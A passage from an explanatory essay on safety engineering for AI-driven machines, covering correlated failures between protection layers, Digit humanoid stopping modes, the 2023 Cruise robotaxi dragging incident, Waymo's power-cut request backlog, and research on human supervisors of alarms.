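| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1% overlap doubles the joint miss rate. Once the overlap is 10%, improving the layers in other ways achieves little. Making all the other misses ten times rarer would lower the joint rate only to about 1 in 1,000, and adding a third layer with the same weakness would help about as little. A designer would do better to look for whatever defeats both layers at once.

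Muting puts the forklift in the last row of the table. When the cameras miss a person, the software keeps the onboard sensors muted, so they can't catch the miss however good they are. The joint miss rate while the forklift is in the trailer is therefore the cameras' miss rate, even though the cameras and onboard sensors work from different positions and might otherwise share few misses.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

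By the 1980s, engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. This raised the practical question of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and published the results in a 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

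Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct results in more than 99% of tests. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The expected figures below are calculated from each program's failure rate, and the last row averages over all possible pairs.

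| Event | Observed per million tests | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| An average program fails | 702 | – |
| At least two of the 27 programs fail | 1,255 | About 126 |
| Both programs in an average pair fail | 13 | About 0.4 |

In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the overlap.

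About half of the 45 faults found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. A crouching or partly hidden worker may be similarly hard for many different detectors.

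Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The original paper had already addressed some likely objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, for example, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The researchers also acknowledged that they had tested only one small application. They concluded that the combined reliability of several versions might be lower than one would predict by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that extra versions were useless.

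Their figures support both parts of that conclusion. An average pair of programs failed together about 1/54 as often as a single program failed, a large improvement. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together only about 1/1,900 as often. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have expected about 1/36 as many joint failures as occurred.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail. Shared failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to rule them out. Demonstrating performance level d presents a similar problem, since it would take three million hours of testing.

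*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) attributes renewed interest in the method to language models, which can write extra versions cheaply. Cost was a major obstacle when people had to write each one. But 27 versions from one language model may share more faults than programs written by 27 students. The same concern applies to camera networks trained on the same images.

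### Whether safety and productivity are still in tension

NVIDIA says that safety and productivity are "no longer in tension" in the trailer design, and there is a reasonable argument for this. An external camera can detect a worker approaching from behind the forklift or around a corner. This gives the system better evidence than onboard sensors alone, so it could reduce both false alarms and missed detections. The design is also safer than leaving the onboard protection off for the whole job, because it restores the protection when the cameras detect someone.

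But the company's announcement gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or measured gain in speed, and choosing the settings still means trading false stops against missed people. Suppose muting saves 10 minutes per trailer, someone enters during muting at one trailer in 20, and the cameras miss 1% of those people. The forklift would then work unprotected near a person at one trailer in 2,000. If one in 50 of those encounters caused a serious injury that the onboard sensors would have prevented, there would be one such injury per 100,000 trailers. Muting would save about 16,700 hours of forklift time for each of these injuries. These inputs are assumptions, and an operator needs real values before deciding whether muting is justified.

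NVIDIA describes trailer loading as a "safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing and certification company. A safety concept sets out how a system should deal with hazards. Inspecting it can find gaps in the reasoning, but does not measure how often the finished system will miss a person at a particular dock. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Physical AI Full stack safety*, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the underlying hardware and software for certification readiness in June 2026. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers use its components, but an outside agency still has to certify the final product.

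EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* takes the opposite position, that AI may plan routes but a separate system with verifiable logic must stop the robot before it reaches a worker. That system should have an assessed performance level and work even when the AI misreads its surroundings. NVIDIA's decision maker has simple, verifiable logic, but it does not meet this standard because its inputs come from AI perception.

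The article's main example, however, supports assessing the risks at each site, which the article also recommends, rather than banning AI. In 2018 a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. According to the article, the robot did what its designers intended, but nobody had accounted for what it was carrying. Conventional sensors also have a problem in the trailer, where they cause the false stops that make people want to mute them.

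The danger comes mainly from letting the AI turn protection off. If the cameras could only slow the forklift earlier, the onboard sensors would still work as before when the cameras missed a person. To allow muting without relying on AI, a warehouse could fence off the loading area, have someone check that it is empty, and fit a gate with a switch that restores the protection when the gate opens. Workers could then no longer walk through the area during loading, so the warehouse would lose some convenience and floor space.

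A warehouse remains responsible for the result whichever arrangement it chooses. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), guidance from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that when an AI system fails to flag a hazard, an employer cannot credibly use the absence of an alert as a defence. In the trailer design, the protection also stays switched off as long as there is no alert.

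## Interventions that can themselves injure: the Digit humanoid and the Cruise robotaxi

When a forklift stops for no reason, it stays upright and the warehouse loses a little time. A machine's safe state is the condition it enters when something goes wrong, and for most factory machines that means standing still with the power off. Some machines lack such a simple option. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, can fall over if it loses power. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, detected that it had hit something and pulled over as designed, dragging an injured pedestrian along the road.

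### What a fall can do

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power removes its balance as well as its ability to walk. One earlier version of Digit is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs 65 kg. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about

65 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 570 joules.

That is nearly six times the energy of the falling 10 kg box in the factory example, and about 360 times the limit given there for contact with the chest. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real fall would differ from this because the knees and hips would buckle, but the robot might also be carrying a heavy bin.

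This changes the stopping rule. If an injury costs 1,000 units and a stop that keeps the robot on its feet costs 1, the threshold is about 0.1%, as in the kitchen example. Now suppose that the only available stop cuts the power and makes the robot fall, which costs 20 units in repairs and injures someone one time in 200. Each stop then costs

20 + 1,000/200 = 25 units,

and is worth making only when the chance of an injury exceeds 2.5%. These costs are invented, but they show why a robot with a dangerous stop needs much stronger evidence before it uses one. A gentler stop lets the designer choose a more sensitive threshold.

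### Digit's stops, generation by generation

*Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' own account of its safety work, describes how the company developed a gentler stop for Digit. Up to the robot's third generation, its only safety function was a remote emergency stop, which helps only if someone notices the danger and presses the button in time.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. When the two had trouble communicating, Digit fell, presumably because losing the signal cut power to its joints. Treating a lost signal as a sign of danger is normally good practice, as with a light curtain, but on Digit it made a communication fault dangerous. If each robot's connection dropped once every 100 operating hours, a fleet of 20 robots working 16 hours a day would have about three falls a day.

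The next version had a dedicated safety controller, an industrial computer that can step in if the main software makes a mistake. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the controller provides safety functions at performance level d, the usual level for industrial robots. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, and then cuts the power. Digit makes the same controlled stop if it loses communication, so a dropped connection no longer causes a fall.

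A controlled stop depends on working motors, sensors and balancing software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for stopping. If the software is swinging an arm, keeping the power on prolongs the danger. If a failed controlled stop does five times as much harm as the fall caused by cutting the power immediately, the controlled stop is still the better choice unless it fails more than one time in five. A designer can improve on both options by having the safety controller check the joints first and cut the power only if they are not responding.

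Stopping gently also takes longer, so the robot has to keep farther from people. In the factory example, a robot arm that stopped in 0.3 seconds had to stay 1.19 metres from a worker. If a robot walking at 1 metre per second takes one second to stop and travels half a metre in that time, the same formula gives 2.66 metres. A fall towards the worker could add as much as the robot's height, bringing the total to about 4.4 metres.

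Agility therefore kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. Unlike the stops, a barrier that is strong enough and far enough from the robot protects people whether the robot stands, falls or swings its arms. But barriers take up space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, 150 enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

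### Digit 5 and its three responses

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, says the robot can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), up from about 35 pounds for its predecessor. Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

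Agility calls its aim "cooperative safety", which Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, distinguished from collaborative safety (Tech Briefs, 2025). In a collaborative application, a person and a robot may handle the same object at once, while in a cooperative one they share a space but do not touch the same things. Wise also explained that methods from wheeled warehouse robots are not enough, because those robots stay safe by keeping away from everything, whereas a humanoid must touch things to be useful. Digit therefore has to tell a person from a bin, much as the experimental factory detector described earlier had to tell workers from carts.

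When Digit 5 detects someone, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. Agility's chief technology officer said the choice depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the response it triggers. The entries below are inferences from the movements, not measurements of Digit 5.

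| Response | Cost if nobody is there | Danger it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Moves out of the way | A short detour | The robot may step towards a person it has not detected |
| Stops | A wait, and perhaps a blocked aisle | The robot still has to balance, so a second fault can make it fall |
| Sits down | The time to sit, wait and stand up again | The robot may trap a foot, or become an obstacle that people trip over |

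Suppose a detour takes 3 seconds, a halt 10 seconds, and sitting down and getting back up 30 seconds. With 20 false alarms an hour, the robot would lose 1 minute of every hour if it always took a detour, just over 3 minutes if it always halted, and 10 minutes if it always sat down.

Sitting disrupts the robot's work more than any other response, but it is the most stable position because a seated robot can't fall far. The robot could sit only when a person is close or likely to stay, and detour or halt on weaker evidence, just as a factory arm can slow down before it has to stop. But if someone suddenly appears at arm's length, the robot may not have time to sit, and could hit them while sitting down.

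Frequent false alarms can also add to the danger. At 20 false alarms an hour, a robot that sat down at every alarm would sit and stand back up 160 times in an eight-hour shift, making 320 changes of posture. If one change in 100,000 ended in a fall, a fleet of 150 robots would have a fall about every two days. Most would hurt nobody, but all would result from safety responses to false alarms.

### Claims, inspections and a draft standard

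Agility has sometimes claimed more in public than the evidence supported. In May 2025 Wise told a trade conference that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids. In an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility called cooperative safety a hard problem and added "we have solved it", although the robot in question was not due until the end of the following year.

*Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the market blog New Market Pitch, reports that a laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety agency inspected an earlier Digit at a customer's site in November 2025, and that the robot passed. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says that a recent audit covered mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, and describes the company's robots as "certified fleets". Those robots could not detect people and worked behind barriers, so inspecting one cannot establish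 that Digit 5 will notice a worker in an open aisle.

The software that detects people needs its own assessment. Agility is building it on an NVIDIA computer, and the two companies plan to check it in NVIDIA's inspection laboratory against standards including ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels. When NVIDIA announced the arrangement, final certification by an independent body was still to come. Agility sensibly says that the performance of safety-related AI should be quantifiable and that manufacturers should monitor it after deployment, but *Built for the Real World* gives no rate of missed people or false alarms.

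Experience with earlier robots cannot fill this gap. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but even if no dangerous failures occurred, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate is below about 46 per million hours, and that bound is far above the limit for level d. The robots also worked behind barriers, so those hours provide no evidence about people walking past.

There is also no finished standard yet for assessing the whole robot. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

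A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for legged robots and for wheeled robots that balance. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, open to comment from national standards bodies. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so complying with it will not show that a humanoid is safe in a shop or a home. A second part will cover how sites integrate these robots into their work.

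Novanta, a component maker, is helping to draft the standard. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around mid-2028, after a wider vote and final approval. The drafting group wants to define the required safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Agility helps run the project, and one of its employees is the project leader. Agility knows a great deal about robots that fall, but it also has an interest in requirements that its own robot can meet.

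### The collision in San Francisco

Digit's designers knew that stopping the robot could make it fall. The Cruise robotaxi's response was dangerous, but it would have been sensible after a different kind of collision. The most detailed account of the Cruise incident is the engineering firm Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic made her pause in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and later fled.

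| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 21.5 feet (6.6 m) from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and the software detects a collision | 18.6 mph |
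| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement | Moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheels' rotation and starts to stop | Moving |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, not whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide.

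Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. The software commanded braking about half a second later, which reduced the speed at impact by only 0.5 mph. A human driver typically needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, so Exponent concluded that a person would probably have hit her too. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, sets a higher standard in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He argues that the software should have treated a pedestrian trapped in traffic in the next lane as a warning, and points out that the robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane.

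### How the software chose to pull over

The first impact may have been hard to avoid, but the dragging was a separate event that began after the robotaxi had stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car pull over or stay put depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

For this decision, the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so losing track of what the pedestrian was made no difference. It misjudged where she was because it located the impact using the last positions tracked just before the collision. By then, the robotaxi's own body was hiding most of her from its laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded the frontal impact as a side impact, and looked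 for a place to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and started driving again. The robotaxi would have stayed still, even with the wrong map, if the software had not mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact. A correct map alone might also have prevented the movement. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

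A side camera also showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but did not classify or track them. Exponent notes that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

A monitor for mechanical faults finally ended the dragging. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). The monitor limited the injury without detecting a person, and it responded slowly. The robotaxi took three seconds to come to rest, although a firm stop at 0.5 g from its highest speed during the manoeuvre would have taken about 0.7 seconds.

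Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that the company's reports present the most favourable picture possible. The findings about the dragging are more credible because they are unfavourable to Cruise, but the conclusion that a human driver would also have hit the pedestrian deserves more caution.

### The recall and its limits

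In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles and supplied an update. The company said the updated software would have kept the robotaxi where it was on 2 October. In the recall report, Cruise did not explain how the new version decides whether to pull over, or how often it would stay put when pulling over would have been better.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 30,000 miles a year, the fleet would have roughly between three such collisions a year and one every three and a half years. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare.

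Records of past collisions could not have settled the matter either. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that closed the US regulator's investigation in January 2025, covers 2,759 reports from Cruise. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. Even if the software responded wrongly in only one of those five, that record would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. Cruise had ceased operating by the time NHTSA closed the case, so the software update never built up a long record on public roads without a safety driver.

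### A correct alarm with the wrong response

In the four-way table at the start, the collision detector's alarm on 2 October counts as a true alarm because the software detected a real collision as it happened. A tally of misses and false alarms would therefore count it as a success, although the action it triggered made the injury worse. To record this error, developers have to compare the software's response with the best one available.

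| | Staying put was best | Pulling over was best |
|---|---|---|
| **The car stays put** | Correct response | The car blocks traffic or remains in a dangerous place |
| **The car pulls over** | The car may drag an injured person | Correct response |

Suppose a detector misses 1% of collisions with pedestrians, and the software chooses the wrong response to 5% of those detected. Nearly 6% of the collisions then end without the right response. Halving the rate of wrong responses would remove about 42% of these failures, compared with about 8% for halving the miss rate.

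Incomplete records can hide the same error. According to Koopman, Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and a 14-second video that the robotaxi sent to remote staff showed the collision but not what followed. Anyone scoring the software from those records would have seen that it detected a collision, but not that it responded wrongly.

The harms in the table are very unequal. Suppose staying put delays 12 vehicles by 10 minutes each, a total of 2 hours, and dragging a person does harm equivalent to 20,000 hours of delay. The car should then stay put if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that moving would drag someone. The chance is surely much higher after a collision with an object that the software treats as a vulnerable road user.

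Koopman suggests that Cruise's design may have reflected public criticism of its robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, Cruise, like Uber when it delayed its cars' braking, risked a rare harm to reduce the common and visible disruption from unnecessary stops.

### Choosing a safe state

The robotaxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stopped condition, and that the document defining it does not claim to cover safety. A car at the kerb usually puts people at less risk than one in a traffic lane, but being there does not protect a person underneath the car.

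A safe choice depends first on the machine's condition. Cruise had planned for five levels of fault. With the mildest, the car could finish its shift. With increasingly serious faults, it would return to base, pull over, slow down gradually while steering out of high-risk areas, or stop quickly in its lane. Digit needs a similar assessment because it can sit down only if its legs work.

Cruise's five levels rank the car by how well it can still drive, without accounting for where people are. Even a car with no faults can be dangerous to move if someone is trapped beneath it. The software therefore also has to track people's positions and detect when it has lost someone. The robotaxi stopped detecting a pedestrian it had been tracking a few feet away. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car. Likewise,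 a humanoid should not sit down if a worker who was behind it a moment ago has disappeared from its sensors.

The third question is what the manoeuvre itself will do. Pulling over moves the car's wheels and underside through a space where an injured person may be lying, and sitting down moves a robot's hips through a space where someone may be kneeling. Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stays on a railway crossing is in greater danger than one that moves, and a robot that freezes in the middle of a lift may drop its load. A robot holding a load may have no safe position to stop in until it has finished lowering it.

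*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that engineers define approved ways for a factory robot to end each action if it loses permission to continue a job, because stopping partway can create new risks. It also recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the plan. Losing permission is different from detecting a fault, but the same test would suit a failure detector. Developers could trigger alarms at random in a simulator, try every available response from the same moment, as in RESCUE, and measure the harm to simulated people and the time lost.

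Five machine conditions, six positions for a person and three responses make 90 combinations, and varying the speed, load or floor adds more. Developers will not test them all, so the machine needs a default for situations it does not recognise. For the robotaxi, the obvious default was to stay stopped until someone had looked at the camera images. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again.

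## Human supervisors: robotaxis asking for help during a power cut

The Cruise robotaxi started moving again before anyone at the company could look at its camera images. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to wait for human help when they are unsure at a junction. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. So many Waymo cars requested help at once that some stood at dark traffic lights and blocked the road.

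### What happened on 20 December

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes its software asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the car then waits until someone answers, which "usually happens promptly". The request is a kind of alarm, and standing still is the intervention. If the employee just approves what the car was about to do anyway, the alarm was false, but on a normal day it delays the car by only a few seconds.

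The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
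| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives most reports of stopped cars |

The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. It attributes the delays to a backlog caused by a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The filing does not explain why the spike came five hours after the first lights failed. The outage may have spread, or nightfall may have made the junctions harder to interpret.

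Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the total is the number of stops, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

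City staff identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They consider this an undercount because crews were too busy to report everything. A stopped Waymo car blocked public transport in seven of the incidents.

Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise collision appears above, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him, since each car behaved as its designers intended and the trouble arose because so many did so at once.

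### How harmless requests become a traffic jam

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance employees are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They answer requests as they arrive rather than watching the cars continuously. This works because cars normally need help at different times.

Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose 20 employees support 800 cars, each car makes one request per hour of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The employees can answer 40 requests a minute but receive only about 13, so cars almost never wait. If the cars request help independently, more than 40 requests would arrive in the same minute about once in 2,000 years.

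Now the power fails. Each car reaches a dark light every five minutes and requests confirmation at half of them, or once per ten minutes of driving. The fleet starts sending 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the employees can answer. Within ten minutes about 250 cars are standing still. The queue stops growing only because a waiting car can't make another request. It settles when the cars send exactly as many requests as the employees can answer:

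800 / (10 + 9.5 + 0.5) = 40 per minute.

The three numbers in brackets are the minutes a car spends driving between requests, waiting for an employee and receiving the answer. Each car stands still half the time, so at any moment 400 of the 800 cars are blocking something, even though none has broken down and the employees have made no mistakes.

This is a common-cause failure of the human layer, because the power cut also burdened the people who might have dealt with the consequences. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more. Dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls took 2 hours 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also struggled in a smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes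 without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### The detector and the person as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed mathematically in *Systems with Human Monitors* that when a person checks a detector's alarms, the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms for the detector alone is not the best for the pair. Thresholds are usually set for the detector alone. They modelled the detector and the person as two imperfect observers of the same process, whose errors partly overlap. The best threshold for the pair depended on how the person divided their attention, and therefore on how much other work they had.

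In a simple example, again with invented numbers, a fleet has 1,000 doubtful moments a day, 10 of them hazardous. A sensitive detector flags 95% of the hazards and 20% of the harmless moments, while a strict one flags 80% and 5%. Staff answer alarms in random order until they run out of time, and an alarm they don't reach prevents no harm.

| Detector | Alarms per day | Hazards caught if staff can check 60 alarms | Hazards caught if staff can check 250 alarms |
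|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 207.5 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| Strict | 57.5 | 8 | 8 |

With enough staff, the sensitive detector is better, but with too few, it catches only a third as many hazards as the strict one. An operator that expands its fleet without hiring more supervisors moves from the conditions in the last column towards those in the column before it, so the old threshold becomes wrong even though the detector has not changed.

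### Whether false alarms or misses do more damage

Experiments show that people do not treat every alarm with equal care, although the example assumes that staff do so for each alarm they reach. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

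In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, and needed some mental arithmetic to tell when it had. Each of the 80 trials lasted 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

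One group had no help, and a second had a spoken alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which error to expect.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
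| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

Sensitivity measures how well people told failures from normal readings, and guessing scores 0. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They eventually agreed with 93% of the aid's true alarms and about a third of its false ones, but took 1.69 seconds to respond to the true ones, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, as fast as with a perfect aid.

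The false alarms also damaged students' reliance on the alarm's silence. That alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But even during silent periods, they followed the target worse than students without an alarm, which suggests they kept glancing at the gauge. The miss-prone alarm also harmed this task, and the difference between the two alarms was small enough to be chance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They also found that frequent false alarms drew attention to the monitored instruments and away from the other tasks.

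Later evidence is less clear. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, includes a simulated baggage-screening experiment with an aid that was right 95% of the time. The thesis reports no evidence that the aid's false alarms hurt people's performance more than its misses did. Both results may be right, because people have less reason to distrust an aid that errs in one case in 20 than one that errs in two cases in five. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants watching for road hazards ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had stopped trusting the system were less affected when it missed something.

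In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time was worse than no aid. The two 60% alarms in the student experiment fit this estimate, since students with either alarm did no better than students without one.

The 70% figure can mislead robot developers because it measures how often the aid is right overall, which is a poor guide when failures are rare. The kitchen detector from the first section is right in 99% of operations, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. In the student experiment, 40 of the 72 alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were real. Supervisors of a reliable robot fleet would see a far lower share of real alarms, and no experiment described here tested people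 under those conditions for weeks at a time.

### Several robots at once

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people remotely guided simulated self-driving cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. As the number of requests rose, cars waited longer and participants missed more requests. The program could present seven requests, but the researchers stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four were already very demanding.

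The way people gave instructions also mattered. They could pick a path the software proposed, place a series of points, or draw the route with the mouse. At the default zoom, one car needed at least three inputs with proposed paths, seven with points and ten with drawing. For four cars, that means an input every ten seconds with proposed paths and every three seconds with drawing. Participants preferred the proposed paths and resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw. Colley and colleagues left out transmission delays, so real operators would have a harder job.

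Average workload can make supervision look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which describes a method for training robot arms, estimates that helping ten of them would take between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. These averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times", according to the paper. If the ten robots needed help independently, at least two would need it at the same time about 3.6% of the time in the busiest case, or about two minutes per hour. If one fault stopped all ten at once, nine would have to wait.

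### What a supervisor can add

A person can know things that a single machine doesn't. An employee who sees requests arriving from dark junctions all over the city can work out that the power has failed, while each car's cameras show only its own junction. People can also phone the police, interpret a firefighter's gestures or send someone to move a car. This takes time, so it works best when the machine can wait somewhere harmless.

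Human supervision adds little when the warning is short. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that having a remote operator take over a fast vehicle within seconds would be unsafe. Connection delay is only a small part of the problem. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for employees in the US and 250 for those abroad, but a person also needs time to look at the scene and understand it. If a failure detector raises its alarm half a second before a robot drops a cup, the robot has to respond automatically, however good its supervisor is.

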